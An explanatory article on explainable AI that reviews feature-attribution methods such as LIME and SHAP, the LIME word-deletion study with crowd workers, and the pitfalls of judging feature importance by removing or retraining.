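# Asking users to remove unimportant features as a test of explanations

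## Feature attribution and how explanations are tested on people

Explainable artificial intelligence is the study of how to show people why a machine-learning model produced a given output. Most models are too large to read, and a single prediction may involve millions of learned numbers, none of which means much alone. Researchers have therefore developed explanation methods, which summarise part of a model's behaviour in a form people can understand, such as a short list of words with a score beside each.

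Some researchers have tried to find out whether such a list helps anyone by giving users an explanation together with a task. In a feature-removal study, users see which features the model relies on and mark those that look unimportant. A feature is one unit of what a model takes in or computes, such as a word, a column of a table or a patch of an image. The researchers then delete the marked features and test whether the changed model performs better.

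### Scoring the words behind a prediction

The distinct words in a document are a simple example of features. A text classifier assigns documents to classes, such as spam and ordinary mail. Many classifiers treat a document as a bag of words, which means they ignore word order and record only which words occur, usually with a number that is high when a word is frequent in that document and rare in others.

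A feature attribution explains one prediction by giving each feature a score for its contribution. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that several well-known methods share one form, a simple sum:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is absent, φᵢ is the word's score, φ₀ is a starting value, and g(z) approximates the model's output. Deleting word i should therefore lower the output by about φᵢ. A negative score means that the word counts against the class in question, so deleting it should make that class more probable. The scores apply to only one document, and a word that decides one prediction may be irrelevant to another.

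The difficulty lies in finding the scores when nobody can read the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed a method called LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which needs no access to the model's insides, only the ability to run it many times. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out how the standard version for text works:

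1. LIME makes altered copies of the document, 5,000 by default. For each copy it draws a random number of words to remove, picks that many words at random, and deletes every occurrence of them.
2. It runs the model on each copy and records the probability that the model gives to the class.
3. It weights each copy by closeness to the original. If a copy has lost s of the document's d distinct words, its weight is exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / 2ν²), where ν, the bandwidth, is 0.25 by default. A copy that has lost a tenth of its words gets a weight of 0.98, one that has lost half gets 0.50, and one that has lost nine tenths gets 0.02.
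4. It fits the sum above to the recorded probabilities, choosing the scores that make the weighted squared error smallest, with a mild penalty on large scores.
5. It shows the user the words with the largest scores, often six or ten of them.

LIME replaces a complicated model with a simple one that should agree with it in the neighbourhood of a single document. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that in two easy cases, linear models and small decision trees, LIME gives large scores to the words that determine the prediction. They also found a weakness in step 3. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth, and the choice can matter a good deal. In one of their experiments, with the same model and document, the word "came" had a negative score at a bandwidth near 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that no simple sum will describe a model that is strongly non-linear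 even close to the document.

Like LIME, Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, uses a sum of word scores, but it takes the scores from game theory. A word's score is the change in the model's expected output when that word becomes known, averaged over every order in which the words could be introduced one at a time. The scores therefore add up exactly to the difference between the model's average output and its output for this document, which LIME's scores need not do.

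### Deleting two words from one document

One example of LIME's scores comes from a model that classifies posts from two online discussion groups, one on atheism and one on Christianity. The model is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, in this case 500. It does well on posts it has not seen, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.92. For one post from the atheism group, it gives Christianity a probability of 0.414 and so correctly chooses atheism.

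LIME's six top words for this prediction are "Posting" (−0.157), "Host" (−0.132), "NNTP" (−0.097), "edu" (−0.051), "have" (−0.011) and "There" (−0.010). All six count against Christianity. The first two scores add up to −0.29, so removing those two words should raise the probability of Christianity by about 0.29. Setting both words to zero in the forest's input, without retraining the forest, raises the probability from 0.414 to 0.684. This rise of 0.27 is close to the expected 0.29 and changes the forest's answer to Christianity.

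The list is a roughly accurate account of how this forest classifies posts, but an absurd account of how to tell an atheist from a Christian. "Posting", "Host" and "NNTP" come from the technical header at the top of each message. Ribeiro and colleagues found "Posting" in 22% of the training documents, and 99% of those documents belonged to the atheism class. A model that relies on the word will score well on further posts from the same collection, but the word won't help it classify an ordinary web page about religion.

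### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, from plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. The list of header words passes a test of faithfulness, since deleting two of them had nearly the predicted effect. But a reader who expects words about God and belief will not find the list convincing.

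The opposite combination, a convincing explanation that doesn't reflect the model, is more dangerous because nothing about it looks wrong. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested saliency maps, which are feature attributions for images that highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered. The researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until nothing it had learned was left, and compared the maps before and after. Maps from a method called Guided Backpropagation hardly changed. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using a trained model. A viewer who sees a bird's outline highlighted will readily believe that the network recognised the bird by its shape, yet the same outline appears when the network can recognise nothing. Not all methods failed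 this test, since plain gradient maps did change as the weights became random.

More recent work has shown that training can widen the gap between how plausible an explanation looks and how faithful it is to the network. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) made pictures of clothing that contained a shortcut, such as a coloured square in the corner that usually matched the class. They then trained networks under a rule that rewarded explanations for highlighting the garment. The share of the attribution that fell on the garment rose by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy on pictures where the shortcut no longer matched the class rose by at most 1.6 points. Training the networks on the garment alone, with the rest of the picture masked out, raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points, though it improved the look of the explanations less. Some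 of the most faithful explanations came from the uncorrected networks and highlighted the coloured square.

People therefore cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who already knew how the model reasoned would not need an explanation. In a review of 70 interpretability papers, Hase and Shen also criticize the common practice of scoring explanations by their overlap with words that human annotators chose. They argue that this practice measures plausibility and may reward misleading methods.

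A user's success at a task may be no better than the user's opinion as evidence that an explanation is accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the model more when the highlighting looks sensible, and their decisions improve, even though the highlighting is false about which words the model used. The case is extreme, but the argument applies whenever there is some correlation between how good an explanation looks and how often the model is right.

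Tests without human participants also have problems. Most of them delete words and measure how the model's output changes, as in the example above. A comprehensiveness test deletes the words the explanation names and counts a large drop in the model's score as a success. A sufficiency test keeps only those words and counts a small drop as a success. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that these two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

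Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a model gives a text 0.6 points if it contains "Posting" or "Host" or both, and another 0.4 if it contains "edu", and that the text contains all three words. One explanation names only "Posting" and the other names only "edu". The first scores higher on sufficiency, because keeping only the named word preserves 0.6 points for "Posting" and 0.4 for "edu". The second scores higher on comprehensiveness, because deleting "edu" lowers the score by 0.4, while deleting "Posting" changes nothing as long as "Host" is still there. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a requirement that leaves several choices open, and that anyone who tests for it has to justify those choices for the use at hand.

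### Three levels of evaluation

Faithfulness concerns how an explanation relates to the model, while tests on people measure what someone can do with the explanation. These tests vary widely in how closely they resemble real use. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorted them into three levels that much of the field still uses.

Doshi-Velez and Kim call the most demanding level application-grounded evaluation, in which real users do the real task. If a system is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors make diagnoses with it, and researchers check whether the diagnoses improve. A fair baseline, they add, is how well explanations written by other people help with the same task. Experts are expensive and busy, and the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that researchers who study language models rarely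 attempt such tests.

Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations on people, using simplified tasks that lay participants can do. Participants may choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output for a given input, or say how the input would have to change to produce a different output. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people. Researchers instead measure a formal property that stands in for quality, such as how few features an explanation contains. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this is most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the property matters, and they ask researchers to match their claims to the level of evaluation they used.

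Feature-removal studies usually belong to the human-grounded level. In the best-known one, Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME by having online workers with no training in machine learning do a simplified version of an engineer's task. The survey *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) cites their work as a good example of human-grounded evaluation. A study in which hospital staff repaired a model they were about to use would belong to the higher, application-grounded level. Features can also be removed without human participants. In a benchmark called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which Hase and Shen describe, a program greys out the pixels that an explanation ranks highest, trains a new classifier on the altered pictures and records how far accuracy falls. This is functionally-grounded evaluation, which provides no evidence about users.

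Feature-removal studies fit oddly among tests of explanations on people, because participants mark words to remove but researchers score the resulting model. When participants predict a model's output instead, researchers score their answers, and a correct answer is at least some sign that the participant understands how the model behaves.

Few papers on explainable AI test their explanations on people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 253 used terms that suggested a test with people. They read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had run one. A search of titles and abstracts will miss some studies, but Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold undercount would bring the share only to 7%. Many of the tests they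 found were weak, and asked participants little more than whether they thought the method was explainable.

A feature-removal study requires participants to act on an explanation and measures the result by the model's accuracy. This looks more rigorous than asking participants for their opinion of the explanation, but the result is harder to interpret. LIME only shows users which words to look at, such as "Posting" and "Host". Users remove those words because they already know that they have nothing to do with religion. If the model then improves, it is unclear what the improvement shows about the explanation.

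## How a feature-removal study is run

The standard example of a feature-removal study comes from the 2016 paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and asked them to improve a text classifier by deleting words from it. The texts were about religion, and the workers knew something about the subject.

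### A classifier that fails outside its own collection

The classifier sorts posts from the same two discussion groups as before, one on Christianity and one on atheism. It is a support vector machine, which learns a boundary between two classes of examples, and it correctly classifies 94.0% of held-out posts from the collection. Like the random forest in the earlier example, it relies on header words such as "Posting" and "Host". Removing the headers would not be enough, because the classifier also uses the names of frequent posters, such as "Keith", which can indicate a post's class regardless of what the post is about.

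Ribeiro and colleagues tested the classifier on a shifted test set, meaning test data from a different source than the training data. They collected 819 web pages on Christianity and 819 on atheism from the DMOZ web directory and hand-compiled lists, and called this the religion dataset. Web pages have no newsgroup headers, so a classifier has to use their content to do well. The researchers also trained a cleaned version of the classifier, after using search patterns to remove many of the words that would not generalise from the training data.

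| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on the religion test set |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned by hand | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Since the two classes of web pages are equal in size, guessing would give 50% accuracy, and the original classifier does little better. Cleaning lowers accuracy by 5.4 percentage points on the held-out posts but raises it by 11.7 on the web pages, so an engineer who looked only at the held-out posts would choose the worse model. The table also shows that the researchers had picked a promising case, since they knew before any worker took part that this classifier relied on bad words and that removing them would help.

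### Choosing which documents to show

A LIME explanation covers a single document, and no worker will read thousands of them. Ribeiro and colleagues compared two ways of choosing a few. One was to draw documents at random. The other was an algorithm they call submodular pick, which looks for a small set of documents whose explanations between them cover the words the model relies on most:

1. LIME explains every document in the collection. Call the score of word j in document i Wᵢⱼ.
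2. The algorithm gives each word an overall importance, Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ|), which is high if the word has large scores in many documents.
3. It defines the coverage of a set of documents as the total importance of all words that appear in at least one of their explanations. A word counts once, however many of the explanations contain it.
4. It starts with an empty set and keeps adding whichever document raises the coverage most, until it reaches the number that users are willing to read.

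Suppose that "Posting" has an importance of 2.0, "Host" 1.5, "Keith" 1.2 and "NNTP" 1.0. One document's explanation lists "Posting", "Host" and "NNTP", a second's lists "Posting" and "Host", and a third's lists only "Keith". The algorithm starts with the first document, whose three header words give a coverage of 4.5. The second document would now add nothing, so the algorithm takes the third next, although its explanation has only one word. Finding the best set is too slow for large collections, but this step-by-step method always reaches at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

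### Three rounds of deletion

Each worker saw ten documents, with ten words from LIME's explanation of each, and marked the words the classifier should stop using. In a shorter paper about a public demonstration of LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues show such an interface, where coloured bars give each word's score and the class it counts towards, and clicking a word strikes it out in red. After each worker finished, the researchers retrained the classifier without the marked words. The workers did not know the religion test set existed, so they could judge the words only by their meaning.

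In the first round, ten workers each cleaned the original classifier, which produced ten new classifiers. The researchers generated fresh explanations for each of these and gave them to five workers, which produced 50 classifiers. A third round run the same way produced 250, each cleaned by three workers in turn. The fresh explanations matter because a classifier that has lost "Posting" and "Host" will rely on other words, and the next worker can then see those words.

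Average accuracy on the religion test set rose with every round, and it rose more when the algorithm chose the documents than when they were chosen at random. The paper gives the final accuracies only in a chart. A round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, so three rounds took just under 11 minutes. Workers removed an average of 200 words per path when the algorithm chose the documents and 157 when the documents were random.

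Each worker saw ten documents with ten words each, so the three workers on a path saw at most 300 different words between them. They deleted at least two thirds of the words they saw with the algorithm's documents and at least half with random documents, so most of what this classifier relied on looked wrong to them.

The users also largely agreed with one another. At least half of them selected 174 of the 200 words, and all of them selected 68. The spread in accuracy between paths narrowed from round to round, and later users made up for poor starts by earlier ones. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the users were converging on similar, correct models. However, people who share an idea of what religion is about would likely agree on the words whether or not they understood the classifier.

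In this experiment, the "unimportant" words are those that workers think matter least to the task, chosen from LIME's list of the words that matter most to the model. A word that hardly affects the model will not be on the list, so workers cannot delete it, even if it would be poor evidence of someone's religion. Each deletion therefore removes a word the model was using, and the retrained model has to rely on the remaining words instead.

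### Simulated users

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on simulated users, which are programs that respond to an explanation by a fixed rule. The classifiers had to sort 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews into positive and negative. In a preliminary test without real or simulated users, the models could use at most ten words in any prediction, and LIME's lists recovered more than 90% of the words they used.

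The next experiment tested how well explanations help a simulated user decide whether to trust a single prediction. The researchers labeled a random quarter of all words untrustworthy. A prediction counted as trustworthy if removing those words from the review left it unchanged. The simulated user saw only the explanation, so it subtracted the scores of the untrustworthy words and rejected the prediction if the remaining sum pointed to the other class. Across two sets of reviews and four kinds of classifier, decisions based on LIME's explanations had F1 scores between 92 and 97 out of 100. The scores were 82 to 94 for a gradient-based method, 45 to 58 for a greedy method that removes the most influential words until the prediction changes, and about 14 for lists of random words.

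The comparison with the greedy and random lists favors LIME. Those lists have no scores that a user could subtract, so the researchers had the simulated user reject a prediction if even one word on the list was untrustworthy. When a quarter of all words are untrustworthy, a random list of ten will include at least one of them about 94% of the time. The user therefore rejects nearly every prediction, which accounts for most of the random lists' low score. The gradient method is a better comparison because the researchers tested it under the same rule as LIME, and LIME's lead over it is much smaller.

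In another simulation, the user had to choose between two models. The researchers added ten artificial words to the reviews. In the training and validation data, each word appeared in 10% of the reviews in one class and 20% in the other, so a model could learn to use it. In the test data, it appeared in 10% of both and was useless. The researchers trained pairs of random forests until they found a pair with validation accuracies within 0.1% of each other but test accuracies at least 5% apart. The simulated user marked every artificial word in a number of explanations as untrustworthy, then chose the model with fewer predictions that depended on the marked words. Over 800 runs, LIME led to the better model more often than the greedy method. It did best when the algorithm chose the reviews, especially if the user saw only a few.

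All these simulated users recognise an untrustworthy word whenever they see one, so the simulations can show that LIME's scores are accurate enough to help someone with perfect judgement about words. They don't test whether real people have that judgement, which depends on the task. Header words are easy to recognise, but a word that is misleading for a subtler reason may look sensible.

### Choosing a classifier and spotting a bad one

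Ribeiro and colleagues repeated the choice between two models with real people, using the original and the hand-cleaned religion classifiers. Mechanical Turk workers saw both classifiers' explanations side by side for six documents, with six words in each explanation, and said which classifier would do better in the real world and why. The four conditions, with 100 workers each, combined explanations from LIME or the greedy method with documents chosen at random or by the algorithm. Workers tended to choose the cleaned classifier in every condition, and did best with LIME and the algorithm's documents. Singh's *Explaining Black-Box Machine Learning Predictions*, a set of slides on this work, puts the success rate in that condition at 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. Most workers said they based their choice on which classifier used the more meaningful words. This is nearly the same judgement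 as in the deletion experiment, applied to a whole list instead of word by word.

For the paper's last experiment, the researchers deliberately built a bad classifier for telling wolves from huskies in pictures. In its 20 training pictures, every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to predict "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture. The 27 participants, who had training in machine learning, first saw ten of its predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, and the other two were a husky in snow classified as a wolf and a wolf without snow classified as a husky. The participants said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing the same pictures with LIME's explanations.

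Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 people trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. This is the paper's only experiment with people that recorded what they thought without an explanation. The same people looked at the same pictures twice, so the second look may have caused some of the change, but probably not all of the rise from 12 to 25.

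### The choices in any such study

Anyone who runs a feature-removal study has to decide who the users are, what they see, what a deletion does to the model, how many rounds to run, which data to test on and which groups to compare. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) reviews 15 studies that used feedback on explanations to repair a language-processing model, and uses the LIME deletion experiment as its worked example. The studies differ on most of these decisions.

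Seven of the 15 studies used participants the researchers had selected, three used crowd workers, four used only simulated feedback, and one did not report who gave the feedback. Crowd workers are cheap and numerous, but the quality of their answers varies. They also need a task that lay people can judge well, such as sorting texts by topic. Lay people are generally bad at detecting fake reviews or telling who wrote a text, so their deletions would mean little on those tasks. A study of a model that classifies medical records would need doctors. Simulated feedback is cheaper still, but it leaves out real people's errors, interruptions and boredom.

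Users can object only to what the explanation shows them. Most of the studies that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni reviewed use explanations of single predictions, such as LIME's, and going through these one by one takes users a lot of effort. A summary of the whole model is quicker to read but may not show less obvious faults.

Allowing users only to remove features also limits their feedback, because they cannot say that an important word is missing. In *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning* (2007), Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues gave 13 students printed emails, a program's guess at the right folder for each, and an explanation of the guess, and let them suggest any improvement. Of their 331 suggestions, 53% were to add or remove features. Others were to change a word's weight, treat two words as a unit, or consider who had sent the message.

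Stumpf and colleagues also found users blaming the classifier for what the explanation left out. One student objected that the classifier had based a decision only on the keyword "points". The classifier had used every word in the message, but the explanation highlighted only the top-weighted words that the message shared with a similar one. In a deletion study, a user with the same impression might remove a word because of how the explanation was made, and the researchers would record the removal as a fault in the model.

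The effect of a deletion also depends on the method. Researchers may mask the feature by setting it to zero, as in the earlier random forest example, or retrain the model so that it can rely on other features instead. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni knew of no study that had compared the available techniques to find which suits each task. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, have since made such a comparison for one image classifier, which identifies 200 species of birds by comparing parts of a picture with prototypes, small image patches that it learned in training. They had added coloured squares to the training pictures of 100 species, using a different colour for each species, and some of the prototypes focused on the squares. They asked 31 crowd workers to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a square. On average, each worker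 removed 81 prototypes in about 34 minutes.

The researchers then applied each worker's deletions in four ways and measured the change in accuracy on validation pictures:

| What happens to the deleted prototypes | Average change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Their weights go to zero, with no retraining | −6.4 |
| Retraining of the last layer, with a penalty on their weights | −0.6 |
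| The researchers' own method, which finds an almost equally good model that does not use them | −0.5 |
| ProtoPDebug, an earlier method that retrains the network to avoid them | +0.8 |

The outcome ranges from a clear loss to a slight gain, even though the workers, explanations and deletions were the same in every row. The gain is also unreliable, since results for ProtoPDebug had a standard deviation of 10.4 points and some workers' models were much worse than before. Retraining with a penalty can leave "deleted" prototypes with some weight, so they still influence the model.

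Some features can't be removed without a large loss of accuracy. Donnelly and colleagues also pruned a classifier of skin lesions, in which 10 of the 21 prototypes either missed the lesion or duplicated another prototype. Removing nine of them raised test accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%. When the researchers removed the tenth as well, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

With more rounds of removal, users can fix the worst faults first and then see what the repaired model relies on. But each change can look right for the example on the screen while the changes together make the model worse. Wu, Weld and Heer found in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning* that interactive feature selection did not improve models on average.

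The choice of test data can reverse the result. Hand-cleaning lowered the religion classifier's accuracy on held-out posts but raised it on web pages, and the workers' deletions would probably have done the same. If Ribeiro and colleagues had tested only on held-out posts, they might well have reported that lay people make a good classifier worse. Giving users feedback also matters. In the public demonstration of LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues showed participants their score on a hidden test set and a leader board of everyone's accuracy, which would let people find good deletions by trial and error. The workers in the main experiment had no such feedback.

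The last decision is which groups to compare. Ribeiro and colleagues compared workers who saw documents chosen by the algorithm with workers who saw random ones. Both groups had LIME's explanations, so the comparison tests ways of choosing documents. The experiment had no control group that did the same task without explanations, for instance by reading the same documents with no words highlighted and striking out whatever looked irrelevant.

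Two other pieces of evidence come close to filling this gap, but neither shows how many of the 200 words the workers would have struck out without LIME's scores, and so how much of the gain in accuracy was due to the explanations. Singh adds a line to the chart of the results for a classifier labelled "Train by us (without explanations)", presumably the hand-cleaned one, but the researchers who cleaned it already knew what was wrong with the data. Ribeiro and colleagues also cite *You are the only possible oracle*, by Groce, Kulesza and colleagues, whose participants looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the same newsgroup collection and did not notice its serious problems. Those participants were testing the classifier, and nobody had asked them to delete its irrelevant words.

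## Unimportant to the model and unimportant to the task

A feature can be unimportant because the model barely uses it or because a person considers it irrelevant to the task, and the two don't always coincide. In the LIME experiment, workers removed words like "Posting" as irrelevant to religion, although the classifier relied on them heavily.

A feature is unimportant to the model if deleting it leaves the model's output unchanged. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, make this exact. Take a model f and a set of inputs. Feature i can be discarded over that set if, for any two inputs a and b in it,

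a and b agree on every feature other than i ⟹ f(a) = f(b)

This is a fact about the model, regardless of what anyone thinks of the feature. It also depends on the set of inputs, since a word may have no effect on the model's output for any newsgroup post but still change its output for a web page.

A feature is unimportant to the task if a person judges that it should not affect the answer. People can make this judgement without seeing the model, and they can be wrong.

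The two senses give four combinations:

| | Relevant to the task | Irrelevant to the task |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses it | "great" in a classifier of product reviews | "Posting" in the classifier of posts about religion |
| The model does not use it | "Broncos" in a question about where that football team practised | "the" in a review classifier whose designers filtered out such words |

A feature-removal study is meant to get users to remove words like "Posting", which the model uses but should not. Users may also misjudge a useful word like "great" and delete good evidence. The model wrongly ignores "Broncos", and deleting words can't fix that. If a user deletes "Broncos" because of its low score, a retrained model can never learn to use it. Deleting "the" has no effect, so researchers who only count deletions may credit users with fixing a fault that did not exist.

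### When a low score does not make deletion safe

Scientists often judge a feature's overall importance by averaging the absolute values of its SHAP scores across a dataset, then concentrate on the features with the highest averages. Bhattacharjee and colleagues list examples from several sciences, including a study of wastewater treatment that looked closely at 4 of its 32 features. They proved that a feature with an average of zero may not be safe to discard, because a model can depend on a feature whose SHAP score is exactly zero for every input that ever occurs.

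This happens because SHAP, in its usual version, fills in features that are not yet known with values from across the dataset, without regard to which values go together. It may combine the age from one record with the height from another and run the model on a two-year-old who is 1.8 metres tall. The model's outputs for such impossible inputs then affect the scores for real inputs.

A model with two features is enough to show the problem. Each feature takes the values 0, 1 and 2, but only four of the nine combinations ever occur, all equally often. The table gives the model's output for each combination, with brackets around those that never occur:

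| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 | x₂ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | (0) | 1 | (0) |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | (1) | 1 |
| x₁ = 2 | (3) | 0 | (3) |

The model plainly uses x₁. When x₂ is 1, the output is 1 if x₁ is 0, and 0 if x₁ is 2. To find the SHAP score of x₁ for the input (0, 1), average the change it makes when it becomes known first and when it becomes known second:

1. Before anything is known, the expected output is the average over the four real inputs, 0.75. If x₁ = 0 becomes known first, SHAP fills in x₂ with 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. The expected output is then ¼ × 0 + ½ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = 0.5, a change of −0.25.
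2. If x₂ = 1 is already known, SHAP fills in x₁ in the same way and expects ¼ × 1 + ½ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = 0.75. When x₁ = 0 becomes known, the output is 1, a change of +0.25.

The two changes average to zero. They are +0.75 and −0.75 for the input (2, 1), and +0.25 and −0.25 for each of the other two real inputs, so x₁ has a score of zero for all three. But a user who removes x₁ cannot reproduce the model's outputs.

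Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed their counterexamples by having a program search for outputs that would cancel in this way. The counterexamples show that the common practice isn't guaranteed to work, but they don't show that it often fails. Someone could also cause cancellation deliberately. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite earlier work by Slack and colleagues, who exploited SHAP's use of unrealistic inputs to make an unfair model look fair.

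They address this by shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the scores, so that every combination of values can occur. In the small example, this raises the average absolute score of x₁ from zero to 0.34. They prove that a feature's score is zero for every possible combination if and only if the model does not depend on that feature. For small scores, the guarantee is approximate. If the model has d features and outputs between 0 and 1, and a feature's average absolute score on the shuffled data is at most ε, then some function that doesn't use the feature differs from the model by a mean squared error of less than d²ε. A similar bound, with an extra error term, holds for KernelSHAP, the usual method of approximating SHAP scores.

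The bound weakens quickly as the number of features grows. With 20 features, an average score of 0.0001 guarantees a mean squared error below 0.04, which still allows a typical difference of 0.2 in a probability. For a text classifier with thousands of words, the average score would have to be almost exactly zero for the bound to be useful. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that better methods exist for eliminating features, and offer theirs to people who already use SHAP to do this.

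### When a high score does not make a feature indispensable

A high score can mislead in the opposite direction if other features carry the same information. *MinShap* (2026) gives an example in which X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃, and X₃ influences the outcome, with random noise added at each step. A model that has X₃ predicts no better when given the other two features. But Shapley scores, on which SHAP is based, still credit X₂ in every order where it is added before X₃. If the scores divide up the variance that the features explain, they are 1/3 for X₁, 5/6 for X₂ and 11/6 for X₃, so X₂ receives more than a quarter of the total.

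The same thing happened on a much larger scale in a test of programs that detect attacks on networks of connected devices. In *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, Tolay (2026) trained several models on records with 39 features each, including XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. XGBoost's built-in importance measure, which is not SHAP, put most of the weight on a feature called "Number". This feature separates the two classes well, with a median of 10 in harmless traffic and 100 in attacks. Tolay then retrained the model without it. On about three million test records, the F1 score fell by only 0.00002, from 0.985597 to 0.985574. A single decision tree also did almost as well without "Number", and its false alarm rate fell from 0.97% to 0.82%.

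Several other features in these records separate attacks from harmless traffic, which would explain why the retrained model lost so little. The original XGBoost model did use "Number", and might have done badly if Tolay had blanked it out without retraining. So "Number" may be important to an already trained model but unimportant to the next model trained on the same data.

Salih (2025), in *Re-Visiting Explainable AI Evaluation Metrics to Identify The Most Informative Features*, repeatedly removed the feature with the highest SHAP score and retrained the model. In data on diabetes, the top feature was people's rating of their general health, and removing it lowered the F1 score only from 0.7318 to 0.7221. In simulated data with many overlapping features, removing the top two left the score at 0.7899. Salih tested the models on their training data, so the scores mean little, but they agree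 with Tolay's result.

If users in a feature-removal study delete "Posting" but leave "Host", the retrained model's behaviour may therefore hardly change, even though they were right that "Posting" is unimportant to the task.

### Deleting with and without retraining

Images have far more redundancy than tables. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced the remove-and-retrain test, ROAR, in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced pixels with the average colour in both the training and the test pictures of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, then trained new networks from scratch, five times for each setting. Accuracy was 76.68% with intact pictures and still 63.53% with 90% of the pixels removed at random. Neighbouring pixels tend to resemble each other, so a scattered tenth of them preserves most of the information a network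 needs.

Without retraining, the same random removal cut accuracy to 0.5%. The pictures had lost the same pixels in both cases, so most of this drop came from testing the network on a kind of picture that was absent from its training data. This is the unfamiliar-input objection to tests that delete input features without retraining the model. A large drop in accuracy may mean that the deleted features mattered, or only that the altered inputs are unlike the training data.

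Hooker and colleagues also ran a small experiment with 16 artificial features, only four of which carried information about the label, and deleted the other 12 first. A fixed linear model got worse quickly, while retrained models did so only once informative features were deleted too. Hooker and colleagues take this as proof that retraining is the better test. The result can also be read differently, because the fixed model was using the 12 features it lost. All 16 features share a source of random noise, and a linear model fitted to them gives weight to the 12 uninformative ones to subtract that noise from the rest. A retrained model does not need them because it can cancel the noise with the four that remain.

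Hase, Xie and Bansal, in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, likewise think that the original objection needs a better argument. If someone replaces a word and the output of a fixed model changes, the replacement clearly caused the change. They object instead that the size of the change may have little to do with what the model learned. Suppose researchers train a language model to classify single words as positive or negative, then explain its predictions by swapping the word for a "mask" symbol. The model never saw that symbol during this training, so its output for the symbol depends largely on factors such as its random starting weights. Every importance score compares the prediction for the original word with that arbitrary output, but people who read the scores expect them to describe what the model learned from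 data.

Hase and colleagues make the altered inputs familiar to the model. During training, they add a second copy of each text with the same label but only 5% to 50% of its words, chosen at random. This lowers accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets, and the resulting models handle deletions much better. Researchers can then test explanations of the model they intend to use, which they can't do with ROAR. The objection is also weaker for a bag-of-words classifier like the one in the LIME experiment, because any document lacks most of the vocabulary and a post without "Posting" is not unusual.

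Retraining avoids unfamiliar inputs, but Hooker and colleagues concede that the model they test is not the one that produced the explanation. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes that ROAR therefore mostly indicates how well an explanation method finds the key features of the dataset. Hase and Shen find the same confusion throughout the literature, where papers rarely distinguish between claims about the importance of features to one trained model, to the family of models that a training procedure could produce, and to the task itself.

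*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) shows that a feature can be important to the task but unimportant to the model. In its simplest case there are two features, one that always equals the label and one that is random. An accurate explanation method reports whichever feature the model relies on, which may be the random one. A second method ignores the model and always names the feature that equals the label. The second method's output contains no information about the model, but it scores better under ROAR because deleting that feature always leaves the retrained model with nothing to learn from.

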